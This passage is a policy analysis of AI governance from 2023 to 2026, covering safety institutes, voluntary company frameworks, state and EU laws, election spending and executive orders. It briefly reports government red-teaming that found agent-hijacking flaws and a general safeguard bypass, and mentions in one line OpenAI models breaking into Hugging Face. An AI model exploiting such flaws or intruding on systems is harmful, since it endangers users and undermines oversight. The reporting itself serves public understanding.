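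The summits contributed more to connecting the institutes. The statement of intent that governments signed in Seoul led to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its members renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science in December 2025.

The British institute also helped companies carry out their Seoul promises. *Emerging practices in frontier AI safety frameworks*, by Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, gave companies guidance on identifying and reducing risks and on assigning responsibility internally. The Seoul text covers these subjects only briefly, so a company that wanted to keep its promise had reason to use the guidance.

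### What access did the institutes get?

Developers were reportedly slow to give Britain the access they had promised at Bletchley. The American institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), signed agreements with individual companies, starting with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024. It added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*.

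Under the 2026 agreements, CAISI can evaluate models before and after public release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Companies may also provide versions with safeguards reduced or removed. These versions are useful because evaluators can learn little from a model's refusal to help with a weapon about whether it could help if someone got past the refusal.

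The best-documented results are repairs to safeguards. OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that CAISI had found two new security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a web browser for its user. An attacker could have combined them with other weaknesses to take over the agent's session. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic reported the same month that government testers had found a general way around its safeguards, which led it to redesign them instead of fixing only that weakness.

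These were real changes in practice, and no law required the companies to allow the tests. But both accounts come from the companies, and neither company reported that the tests had delayed or stopped a release. Bengio and colleagues note that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025, after tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Since developers run many such tests themselves, this doesn't show that the institutes influenced those releases.

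The US government used legal powers for its most forceful intervention over access to a model in 2026. On 12 June it issued an export control directive that blocked people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, according to CSIS. Officials can't use a testing agreement to keep a model off the market, even if the tests reveal a danger.

### What did the new names change?

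Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and the American institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) that June. CSIS sees the new names as part of a wider move away from the language of safety, like the change from a "Safety Summit" at Bletchley to an "Action Summit" in Paris.

The new names did not reduce testing in the United States, and the number of companies with publicly announced agreements rose from two to five after the change. But a government can change the purpose of voluntary testing without a legislature's approval. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft, and xAI* reports that CAISI renegotiated the first two agreements to reflect the Trump administration's priorities.

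The British institute also shows that a testing body can become good at testing without legal powers. In their statement on the final Code, the drafters praised the institute for recruiting experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind by paying well and hiring quickly. They urged the European Commission to expand the AI Office's safety unit to 100 people, but a year later the office had 38 people working on AI safety. Europe had given the office the power to demand access to models before hiring enough people to make full use of it.

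### Can promises delay a law?

Companies may regulate themselves to discourage governments from doing so. The economists Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett modelled this in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000) as a contest between companies and members of the public, who must spend time and money to campaign for a law.

Suppose a strict law would be worth 10 to the public and a successful campaign for it would cost the public 4, leaving a net gain of 6. If companies voluntarily provide protection worth 7, the law would add only 3, which is less than the campaign would cost, so the companies avoid the law. The public is also better off, with 7 instead of 6, so preventing a law is not always bad for the people it would have protected.

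Maxwell and colleagues also found that American companies cut toxic releases more when the threat of regulation was greater, which they measured by membership of conservation groups. AI developers' behaviour roughly fits this pattern. They made their strongest promises in 2023 and 2024, when Europe was finishing the AI Act and OpenAI itself was calling for governments to license powerful models. Several weakened them after the US government turned against regulation. Growing competition could also explain this, and Anthropic gave it as its reason.

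In the example, the public gains only if companies keep providing the protection. AI developers can easily revise their frameworks. If they withdraw the protection after the campaigners have moved on, the public has to pay for a new campaign and is unprotected in the meantime.

Britain hosted the first summit and relied on voluntary testing, but did not regulate the development of frontier models. The government elected in 2024 promised to do so and had not when *From Turing to Tomorrow* appeared in 2025. Summit promises may have taken the place of a law, but Britain's preference for light rules, which is older than the summits, could also explain both the voluntary testing and the lack of a law. A policy paper from July 2022 already favoured guidance and voluntary measures, and proposed regulating the uses of AI instead of the technology itself.

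There is better evidence from Washington that a voluntary commitment can take the place of a binding rule. After Anthropic limited access to Mythos in April 2026 because the model could find software vulnerabilities, the White House considered making companies submit their most capable models for government review before release. The order it issued in June made this voluntary, according to CSIS. Several developers already had testing agreements with CAISI, which probably made the voluntary option more attractive, although an administration opposed to regulation might have chosen it anyway.

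The White House accord of September 2026 can also be seen as a stopgap while Congress is at an impasse over federal AI law. The impasse began before the accord, but the accord could prolong it if members come to think that the problem is under control. If a company misses one of the deadlines, they might instead become more willing to pass a law.

### Do promises create the practices that laws need?

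Promises can make a law easier to write and pass. Legislators can copy methods that companies have already tried, and companies find it harder to call a rule unworkable when they say they already follow it. Wiener and Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, both used this argument for SB 53. In an interview, *Scott Wiener on his fight to make Big Tech disclose AI's dangers*, he also said the public should not trust the industry to regulate itself or make voluntary commitments. He treated the promises as a reason to pass a law, because companies could otherwise abandon them.

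Arguing that a bill codifies companies' voluntary promises does not always get it enacted. Senator Scott Wiener's office also said SB 1047 codified what the largest companies had voluntarily promised. The Assembly passed the bill by 49 votes to 15, but Newsom vetoed it, objecting that it covered only the largest models and ignored how people used them. He did not object that voluntary promises had made it unnecessary.

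SB 1047 went well beyond the companies' promises. It would have required developers to be able to shut down a model completely and to hire outside auditors, with a penalty for a first offence of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training. SB 53 dropped all of this. An earlier version of SB 53 still included audits from 2030 and a maximum penalty of $10 million, but legislators removed the audits and cut the penalty to $1 million to address opponents' concerns.

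CSIS finds the same pattern across the states, where the most demanding bills failed and modest ones that matched industry practice became law. This fits the view that promises make later legislation easier to pass, but it also suggests that they can limit how much that legislation requires. If legislators can pass only what companies already do, the law will keep companies from dropping those practices but add few new requirements.

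Two laws show that the limit isn't fixed. Illinois made independent audits compulsory less than a year after California had dropped them. In Europe, CSIS reports that *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* found a lot of overlap between a draft of the Code and the existing policies of more than a dozen companies. But the final Code went further than those policies, requiring its signatories to assess four kinds of risk: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* (2025) notes that no company's framework covered all four properly at the time. Meta's left out loss of control, and Anthropic's left out manipulation.

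Even after a law passes, its standard can depend on what companies do voluntarily. SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices". If most companies weaken their frameworks, the consensus may weaken too, and the law would then require less without being amended. The Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework, which is probably safer because one careful company can raise the standard for the rest.

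### When does a joint promise become illegal?

Some of the promises that would help most with safety are legally risky. American antitrust law prohibits competitors from agreeing to restrain trade, for example by fixing prices or limiting what they produce. A court could treat an agreement to release new models more slowly as a limit on production, even if the companies' purpose was safety.

On 4 September 2026, the legislators behind the Californian, New York and Illinois laws called on leading developers to agree to slow down until safety research caught up, with independent checks that they were doing so (Office of Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact* (2026)). Apparently, they did not think their own laws were enough. Two weeks later, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies'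 leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported.

The plaintiffs will need to show more than similar opinions, because rival executives can support the same policy without agreeing to do anything. But a lawsuit is expensive even for a company that wins, so it could discourage the public statements that help developers learn what their rivals would accept.

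Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, but OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea for *AI & Antitrust* (2026), most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

The antitrust risk depends on the kind of promise. A company that publishes a safety framework and sets its own thresholds doesn't restrict what its rivals sell, but a pact among companies to pause together does. If the companies check one another and punish anyone who breaks the pact, it becomes more effective but also more like a cartel. Yet in a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to pause is unlikely to hold without such checks and penalties.

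A legislature can avoid this conflict by imposing the same limit on every developer, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with one another. Without such a law or a waiver, a developer that is willing to pause only if its rivals do has to hope they independently decide to pause too.

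## How do elections and legislative calendars affect when binding rules are adopted?

Elections and legislative calendars have delayed or ended AI bills more often than they have sped them up. The clearest exception is the EU AI Act, which negotiators finished in time for the European elections of June 2024. In the United States, supporters of regulation won control of Congress in the November 2026 midterm elections, starting in January 2027, but did not win enough seats to overcome President Trump's opposition.

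### How a date can change a bill

In many legislatures, a bill that hasn't passed by the end of the term lapses and has to be reintroduced. Opponents can therefore block a bill just by delaying it, which gives its sponsors good reason to compromise before the term ends. The FRONTIER Act, the main bill on advanced AI in the US House of Representatives, will lapse in January unless Congress passes it first.

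The end of a yearly session creates similar pressure. California's legislators passed dozens of bills on AI and privacy on 31 August 2026, the last day of their session, according to Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation*. But a rush can also end in failure. A deal on wildfire liability collapsed that same week, hours before the Assembly was due to approve it, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *California lawmakers conclude the legislative session. Here's what they passed* (2026).

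The governor then has a deadline to act, and the result of missing it varies by state. In California, a bill the governor ignored for 30 days would have become law without a signature. In New York, legislators usually wait for the governor's office to request each bill, and requests for controversial bills often take longer, according to the Adirondack Daily Enterprise's *Hochul signs more bills into law as year ends* (2025). If the governor hasn't acted by the end of the year, the bill fails.

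New York's governor can also offer to sign a bill if legislators agree to change it afterwards. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that these "chapter amendments" range from technical adjustments to much larger changes.

Suppose a governor offers to sign a weaker version of a bill, and the bill's sponsors value the original at 10, the weaker version at 6 and no law at 0. If they refuse, they can try again next year. Refusing makes sense only if they think the original has more than a 60% chance of becoming law then, and a sponsor who is about to leave the legislature may think the chance is much lower.

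Elections can also bring in a government that drops its predecessor's bills or has other priorities. Before an election, candidates may avoid a subject because they fear that a rich industry will pay for their opponent's advertising.

### Do legislators pass more laws before elections?

*Political legislation cycles* (Padovano, 2025) summarises the theory that legislators please lobbies early in a term, when voters have time to forget, and then, shortly before an election, pass laws that voters want.

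In *The political legislation cycle*, Lagona and Padovano (2008) studied the laws the Italian parliament passed between 1948 and 2001. As they had predicted, approvals bunched at the end of each parliament's term, and parliament approved more laws when the governing coalition was more fragmented. *Political legislation cycle in the Czech Republic* (2014) also found that lawmaking increased as elections approached. Padovano and Sy later found sizeable peaks in lawmaking in a sample of 19 countries.

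A simpler explanation for the peaks could be that bills take time to write and lapse at the end of the term, so legislators might finish more of them late even if voters paid no attention. France helps separate the two explanations because it elects its president and parliament separately. *Legislative cycles in a semipresidential system* (Padovano and Gavoille, 2017) used monthly data from 1959 to 2012 and found that the amount of lawmaking varied with the timing of both elections. Lapsing bills can't easily explain a peak before a presidential election if parliament's own term still has years to run. An earlier version of the paper (Padovano and Gavoille, 2013) also found that the cycle grew stronger after a 2000 reform brought the two elections together.

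The effect isn't universal. Padovano and Sy's *Fiscal decentralization, Ideology and Political Legislation Cycles* found legislation cycles mainly in the Italian regions with ordinary statutes, which have less autonomy than the others.

These studies count laws without measuring how strict or important they are, so we can't use them to predict when a legislature will pass a demanding AI law. But some AI laws fit the theory. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed restrictions on chatbots for children on 28 October 2026, six days before voters decided whether to re-elect her, according to the Associated Press' *New York Enacts Ban on 'Unsafe' Chatbot Behavior With Kids* (2026). She had agreed to weaken the RAISE Act, which AI developers disliked, almost a year before the election.

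The political scientist John Kingdon argued in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984) that a new policy needs three things at once: a problem that people in government take seriously, a workable proposal, and favourable politics. They coincide only briefly, so advocates succeed if they already have a proposal when the opportunity comes. Some opportunities are predictable, such as an election or the renewal of an expiring law, and others follow a disaster or scandal.

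Kingdon's account explains why a bill can wait for years and then pass within weeks. It is less useful for prediction, because once a law has passed, an analyst can nearly always find an opening that explains the timing. Comparing bills that failed with bills that passed would test the account better.

### What happened to nine AI bills and laws?

| Rule | What happened | Relevant date | Effect of the calendar |
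|---|---|---|---|
| **EU AI Act** | Negotiators agreed in December 2023; ministers adopted it in May 2024 | European elections, 6–9 June 2024 | Hastened |
| **California SB 1047** | Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024 | End of the two-year session, 31 August 2024 | Delayed a replacement |
| **California SB 53** | Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025 | Signing deadline two weeks later | No clear effect |
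| **California auditor laws (SB 813, AB 1405)** | Newsom signed both on 9 September 2026 | End of the two-year session, 31 August 2026 | Possibly hastened |
| **New York RAISE Act** | Passed in June 2025; signed in December; amended in March 2026 | End of 2025 | Delayed and weakened |
| **Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act** | Introduced in June 2022; lapsed on 6 January 2025 | End of the parliamentary session | Ended |
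| **South Korea's AI Basic Act** | An earlier bill lapsed in May 2024; the new act passed on 26 December 2024 | End of the National Assembly's term | Delayed |
| **UK bill on powerful models** | Promised in July 2024; no bill by the end of 2025 | Next election not due until 2029 | Probably delayed |
| **US FRONTIER Act** | Introduced on 23 July 2026; not passed by early December | End of Congress, January 2027 | Delayed |

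The calendar delayed or ended the rule in six of the nine cases. This count depends on judgements about what would have happened on a different timetable, and the nine well-known cases are not a random sample of AI bills.

The EU had the most useful deadline. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the European Parliament's last session before the next elections was in April 2024. Lawyers and translators needed months before then to prepare the text in the EU's 24 official languages, so negotiators had to settle the main disputes by about the end of 2023. They did so on 8 December, after three days of talks. If they had missed the deadline, the newly elected Parliament could have continued the work, but its many new members might have made new demands.

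The election deadline may have affected what the EU agreed as well as when. In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for general-purpose models and proposed codes of conduct instead. Both sides had reason to settle, because neither knew whether it would be stronger after the elections. The compromise combined a few binding duties with a code that companies could choose to sign.

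Canada's government failed to pass its AI bill, which was part of a larger privacy bill and had spent well over a year in a parliamentary committee. When Prime Minister Justin Trudeau announced his resignation on 6 January 2025, he ended the parliamentary session, and every unfinished government bill lapsed. The government that won the April election did not simply reintroduce the bill. It was already in trouble when the session ended, and a more popular bill might have passed long before then.

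A political crisis doesn't always stop legislation, as South Korea's AI Basic Act shows. A National Assembly committee approved the act on 26 November 2024. A week later President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law, and on 14 December the Assembly impeached him. On 26 December the Assembly passed the act, with 260 of the 264 voting legislators in favor. Both parties wanted the act and had settled its text before the crisis.

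In Britain, the Labour Party won a large majority in July 2024 after promising binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. The government could postpone its bill with little risk, because it did not have to face voters again until 2029 and no existing bill was about to lapse. It had not published one by the end of 2025. Under the theory of legislative cycles, we would expect a bill nearer the next election. But ministers may also have delayed because they wanted to stay close to the Trump administration, a reason that would apply regardless of when the next election was due.

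### Why did California and New York get such similar laws?

California's legislators passed SB 1047 in the last days of their two-year session in August 2024. They had finished their work by the time Governor Gavin Newsom had to decide, so he could sign or veto the bill but not negotiate a new text. He vetoed it and, as Broadband Breakfast's *California State Senator Eyes Pelosi's House Seat* (2025) recounts, set up a working group to recommend rules. State Senator Scott Wiener then had to wait for the next session to introduce a replacement, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto.

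Hochul had more options. The legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* notes that she used nearly all the time available before signing it. During those months, California enacted SB 53, and Hochul opened negotiations by proposing a nearly identical text (City & State, 2025). Legislators won a few stronger provisions, including the shorter deadline for reporting incidents, but accepted a rewritten bill.

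New York's governor signed the bill on 19 December, the deadline for nearly all the bills still on her desk, City & State reported. If she had needed to decide in July, she could not have copied California's law, which had not yet been enacted. The delay may also have saved the bill, since she might otherwise have vetoed the original version.

In 2026, California's legislators again faced the end of a two-year session. The two bills on AI auditors dated from early 2025 and would have lapsed on 31 August if not passed, which may have encouraged legislators to finish them. It was also Newsom's last session as governor. The law professor Chris Micheli told CBS News (*Newsom wraps up final legislative session ahead of California governor's office exit*) that 63% of the bills introduced reached the governor, compared with an average of about 45% over three decades.

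That increase covers bills on every subject, so it is weak evidence about AI in particular. Newsom signed both auditor bills three weeks before the signing deadline, so the deadline didn't determine when he acted on them either. But he waited until the final day, 30 September, to sign laws on AI in the workplace and on screening customers who order genetic material, according to the Governor of California's *California's nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026).

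### Can incidents, industry consent or narrower bills explain the results better?

The same senator sponsored SB 1047 and SB 53, and both reached Governor Newsom at the same time of year. He vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53, so the calendar can't explain the different outcomes. SB 53 was narrower, and large developers fought it less. The calendar does explain why California needed another year to pass SB 53.

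California, New York and the EU all passed their frontier AI laws before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, so a public incident clearly wasn't necessary for binding rules to be adopted. Public attention did affect what the EU's law covered. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, more than a year after the Commission proposed the law, pushed legislators to add duties for general-purpose models. The European Parliament elections then gave them a deadline.

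Incidents can still help pass a bill that is nearly ready. California's legislators passed laws on children's use of social media shortly after Meta announced a $17.1 billion settlement in a child safety lawsuit, Jefferson Public Radio reported. The settlement may have won votes, but legislators had been working on the subject for several sessions. This fits Kingdon's argument that an unexpected event helps most when someone already has a proposal.

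Industry consent explains more about the frontier laws. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, the technology group Tech:NYC (2025) welcomed her decision to align it largely with California's law. But consent isn't always necessary. Connecticut's governor signed a broad AI law even though the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, asked him in May 2026 to veto it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

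Narrow bills can also fail, as Utah's HB 286 did. It used the same computing and revenue thresholds as SB 53 and the same 15-day deadline for reporting incidents, and it passed a House committee without dissent. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that on 12 February 2026 the White House wrote to the Republican leader of the state senate that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which then died in the Senate.

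Utah's legislature meets for 45 days a year, so supporters had about three weeks after the letter to change senators' minds. A longer session would have given them more time, but the main obstacle was the president's influence over his own party. He did not have that influence over California's Democratic legislators.

The cases suggest that a bill's content and the balance of political power usually decide whether it passes, while the calendar affects how long that takes and who can demand concessions. In Canada, the calendar also affected whether the bill passed, because it was delayed for a long time and then never adopted.

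### Did AI money frighten candidates?

An industry can delay a law without changing any election result if legislators avoid the subject for fear that the industry will spend against them. The cryptocurrency industry set an example in 2024, when its political committee spent more than $40 million opposing Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, who lost. AI investors and companies funded similar campaigns in the 2026 elections.

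Leading the Future, a network of committees that favours light federal rules, had $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Its main rival, Public First, which wants stricter oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

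Leading the Future's first major target was Alex Bores, the state legislator who had sponsored the RAISE Act. He lost the Democratic primary for a House seat in Manhattan on 23 June 2026, with 35% to Micah Lasher's 39% when most votes had been counted. Transformer's *What Alex Bores' defeat tells us about AI politics* reports that Leading the Future spent more than $8 million against him, while committees favouring AI safety spent more than $19 million to help him.

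Bores therefore had more AI-related money behind him than against him, and it is unclear how much either side's spending mattered. Lasher already had the support of Hochul and the seat's long-serving congressman, and at least $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. On the prediction market Kalshi, Bores's estimated chance of winning rose from 10% when Leading the Future entered the race to 31% the day before the vote. The attacks brought him national publicity and may have helped him almost as much as they hurt him.

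Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won Nancy Pelosi's House seat in San Francisco in November, although Pelosi had endorsed his opponent, Connie Chan, the Los Angeles Times' *State Sen. Scott Wiener to succeed Pelosi in San Francisco House seat* (2026) reported. He led by 55% to 44% with 57% of votes counted, according to KTVU's *Scott Wiener defeats Connie Chan in California's District 11 race*. Public First gave $3 million to a committee supporting him, according to UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*. Chan is also a Democrat, and housing and health care were prominent in Wiener's campaign, so his victory doesn't show how voters viewed AI law.

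Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler report in *Dems made Big Tech a foil* that Manny Rutinel, who had championed AI regulation in Colorado's legislature, made it more central to his campaign and won a House seat in Colorado. In Utah, Doug Fiefia, the Republican who wrote HB 286, beat a sitting state senator in the June primary by 69.5% to 30.5% after the White House had stopped his bill.

The totals in NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* seem at first to favour the industry's side:

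| Network | Spent | Candidates for Congress who won |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | At least $54 million | 41 of 48 (85%), with two races uncalled |
| Public First | More than $63 million | 10 of 17 (59%) |

But Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats who would probably have won without it, so its success rate, like a company's compliance rate, is a poor measure of influence. In South Carolina, which Trump won by 18 points in 2024, committees linked to the network spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican senator Darline Graham, who lost.

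Winning candidates may not do what their donors want. The network spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds, who won the governorship of Florida and publicly supported state AI rules that the network's funders opposed. Brockman cancelled a planned $25 million donation after OpenAI employees objected to the campaign against Bores.

Legislators' fear is harder to measure than their votes, because a bill that nobody introduces leaves no record. In the summer of 2026, a legislator could have decided to avoid AI because of Bores's defeat. By November there was more reason to fear voters, two-thirds of whom told the NBC exit poll that AI would do society more harm than good. Brown won back a Senate seat even though the crypto industry spent $64 million against him, according to The Straits Times' *US midterms*.

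Money still gives the industry an advantage in Congress, where blocking a bill is much easier than passing one. Most bills need 60 of the Senate's 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, a delaying tactic, so a company that wants no new law needs the support of only 41 senators.

### What did the midterms change in Congress?

The Republican-controlled Congress passed no binding safety rules for frontier models before the election. The most serious attempt began in June, when Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, published a draft. A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. In July, Trahan and Obernolte introduced the FRONTIER Act, which covers risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting.

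*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after the elections of 3 November, Democrats will hold at least 259 House seats and 56 Senate seats in the new Congress. Sixteen days after the vote, Trahan released an outline of a stronger bill. It would expand incident reporting, require disclosures and audits when AI systems help build their successors, and leave stricter state laws in place.

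Obernolte had not agreed to these changes by the end of November. The election therefore strengthened the proposal but put its Republican support at risk. Trahan still needs Republicans because, even if every Democrat votes for a bill, ending a filibuster takes four Republican senators. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members.

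Trump has repeatedly rejected mandatory AI rules. Claims Journal's *Democrats Planning Flood of AI Bills When They Take Control of Congress* (2026) describes two ways such rules could still become law. Democrats could attach them to a bill that Congress has to pass every year, such as the defence bill, which would make them harder for Trump to veto. Or an AI crisis could persuade enough Republicans to vote with Democrats. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, said the chance of legislation was much higher than people expected.

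A new AI safety caucus in the House has members from both parties, and one of its three chairs is a Republican. But National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects attention to move quickly to the 2028 presidential election, and warns that Democrats disagree about licensing, liability and taxes. If that is right, 2027 is the Democrats' best opportunity to pass binding rules.

It is also unclear how much of a mandate voters gave Democrats for safety rules. More than half told the NBC exit poll that AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice. But the president's party usually loses seats in midterms, and The Straits Times also attributes the result to rising prices and the war in Iran. Many voters objected to AI because of the cost of electricity for data centres. Chuck Schumer, who is expected to lead the Senate, named that cost as a priority, but a law on electricity bills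 would not make models safer.

The election is likely to affect developers first through investigations. From January, Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand documents and make executives testify under oath without the president's consent. In October, House Democrats asked five leading companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them, but as the minority they could not compel an answer.

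Jones Walker's *AI After The Midterms* (2026) warns that companies making public safety commitments could face congressional inquiries. A developer that ignored its Seoul promises might have to explain why at a televised hearing, which is not a legal penalty but is harder to avoid than a critical report. The developer could be prosecuted for lying to Congress about the promises, though not for breaking them.

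New binding rules may come sooner from the states than from Congress. Democrats gained six governorships, for a total of 30, and took full control of six more state governments. States can enact laws without Republican votes in Congress, and many state legislatures meet in the first months of the year.

### Did summit dates hasten any law?

A summit gives governments a fixed date and an audience, so it could also encourage them to finish a law. The most likely example is President Biden's executive order on AI, which he signed on 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit. It required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government. The summit probably influenced the date, since the White House had an obvious interest in arriving with something to announce. But the order needed no vote in Congress, so it was much easier to time than a statute.

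The EU's ministers adopted the AI Act on the day the Seoul summit opened, very likely by coincidence. Parliament had approved the text in March, and the ministers voted at a scheduled meeting. The more important agreement came in December 2023, five weeks after the Bletchley summit, and by then negotiators already had the European elections as a deadline.

South Korea is the strongest evidence against a summit effect. When it co-hosted the Seoul summit in May 2024, its own AI bill had been pending in the National Assembly for more than a year. The bill lapsed a week after the summit, when the Assembly's term ended on 29 May. Hosting the summit may still have helped the new bill that passed in December.

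The Paris summit was no more effective at prompting binding rules. Canada let its AI bill lapse five weeks before it began. On 11 February 2025, the summit's final day, the European Commission adopted a work programme that included plans to withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm caused by AI. Governments can prepare a declaration specifically for a summit, but a legislature follows its own timetable and loses very little by missing the summit.

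## Do laws outlast declarations when governments change?

AI statutes have survived changes of government and political mood better than executive orders. President Trump ended the main federal reporting duty for AI developers on his first day in office, but after a year of trying, his administration has not overturned any state's frontier AI law. Declarations also survive, mostly because a government that dislikes one can ignore it.

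### What developers had to report under Biden's order

President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 covered companies that were developing, or planned to develop, models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order (Federal Register, 2023) required these companies to tell the government about their training plans, who held the model weights, and how they protected both from attack. They also had to share the results of safety tests, including tests of whether a model could copy itself, exploit software flaws or help someone make a biological weapon. Owners of the largest computing clusters had to report the clusters' location and computing power.

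The order did not forbid companies from releasing models that had done badly in the tests. Its legal force came from the Defense Production Act, which gives the president powers over industry for national defence. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Key AI Actions Following President Biden's Landmark Executive Order* (January 2024) said that the government had used the act to compel developers to report.

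According to Covington & Burling, the Commerce Department began with a mandatory survey of companies it had identified. In September 2024 it proposed a standing rule, but it had not finished the rule when Trump revoked Biden's AI safety executive order on 20 January 2025. Both the rulemaking and the duty to submit test results stopped that day, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*. A finished regulation would probably have lasted longer, because an agency normally has to propose a repeal and consider public comments before the repeal can take effect.

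### Did companies keep sharing test results?

The voluntary testing agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI made in 2024 with the US government institute now called CAISI outlasted a change of government. Both were still "ongoing" in May 2026, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* reports that the institute had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models.

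The binding part of Biden's testing policy ended with his presidency, but the companies' voluntary testing agreements with the government continued. The agreements suited both sides because Trump's officials could renegotiate them and the companies got free expert testing.

However, the agreements don't replace everything in the order. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the original two did not cover every frontier developer or make test results public. There is also no public evidence that companies kept reporting their training plans or computing clusters. The institute also depends on the administration's goodwill. According to a source in Axios's *How Trump's AI strategy is taking shape* (2026), it had to take down its announcement of new agreements while the White House worked on an AI order. The finished order gave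 the institute no role.

About a year and a half after revoking the reporting duty, the Trump administration was exerting more control over model releases than Biden's order had. The order Trump signed on 2 June 2026 asks companies to give the government 30 days to examine a new model before they share it with other trusted partners. Compliance is voluntary, but ten days later the administration used export controls to restrict access to Anthropic's newest models. It then pressed OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved partners, according to PYMNTS. Axios' *Inside the alternative playbook to AI regulation* (2026) reported that OpenAI released the model widely after negotiations, although the White House said it had neither approved nor disapproved the decision.

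A president can undo an executive order in a day, but the statutes it relied on remain available to later presidents. Trump has not used the Defense Production Act on AI developers, though a successor could use it to restore the reporting duty without a vote in Congress.

Developers find this kind of power hard to plan for. One source told Axios that the government might have avoided the export controls if it had agreed with the industry on how to rate "jailbreaks" (ways of getting past a model's safeguards). The administration finished a voluntary testing framework in August but had still not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Outsiders therefore know less now than under Biden's order about what companies are supposed to share.

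### Why did the EU delay one part of the AI Act and keep another?

The EU's AI Omnibus, a 2026 regulation amending the AI Act, delayed the rules for high-risk systems. These are systems used in sensitive areas such as hiring, credit and policing, or built into products such as medical devices. The Omnibus left in place the duties of companies that provide general-purpose models.

Governments and companies had both asked for a delay. In June 2025, Poland proposed that the EU "stop the clock" on the Act, and the Czech Republic wanted a delay of at least two years, according to IAPP's *European Commission holds firm on AI Act implementation timeline*. Helzer and Torres (2025) declared the US Chamber of Commerce's support for the Polish plan. A month later, the heads of more than 40 European companies, including ASML, Siemens and the model developer Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. They wanted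 the pause to cover general-purpose models as well as high-risk systems, according to Euronews' *Europe's top CEOs call for Commission to slow down on AI Act* (2025).

The European Commission at first refused a delay, then proposed one for the high-risk rules only. These would start 6 or 12 months after it confirmed that technical standards or guidelines were available. CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* lists the latest possible dates under this plan as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into products. The final text fixes these as the starting dates, even if the standards are ready sooner. For stand-alone systems, the delay is 16 months.

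The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gives the late standards as the official reason for the change. A company making hiring software has to meet general legal duties, and without a standard it has to guess what will satisfy a regulator. Developers of general-purpose models already had that guidance in the Code of Practice. Mario Draghi, the former head of the European Central Bank, drew this distinction when he called for a pause on the high-risk rules only, according to Sifted's *Draghi joins calls to pause EU AI Act*. He said that the codes most major developers had signed had clarified their responsibilities.

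A voluntary code therefore seems to have helped protect a binding law. Timing probably helped too, because the duties for general-purpose models had applied since August 2025, and delaying them would have meant suspending rules already in force. Even Mistral had signed the Code soon after asking for a pause. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* confirms that the Omnibus suspends no duty that already applied.

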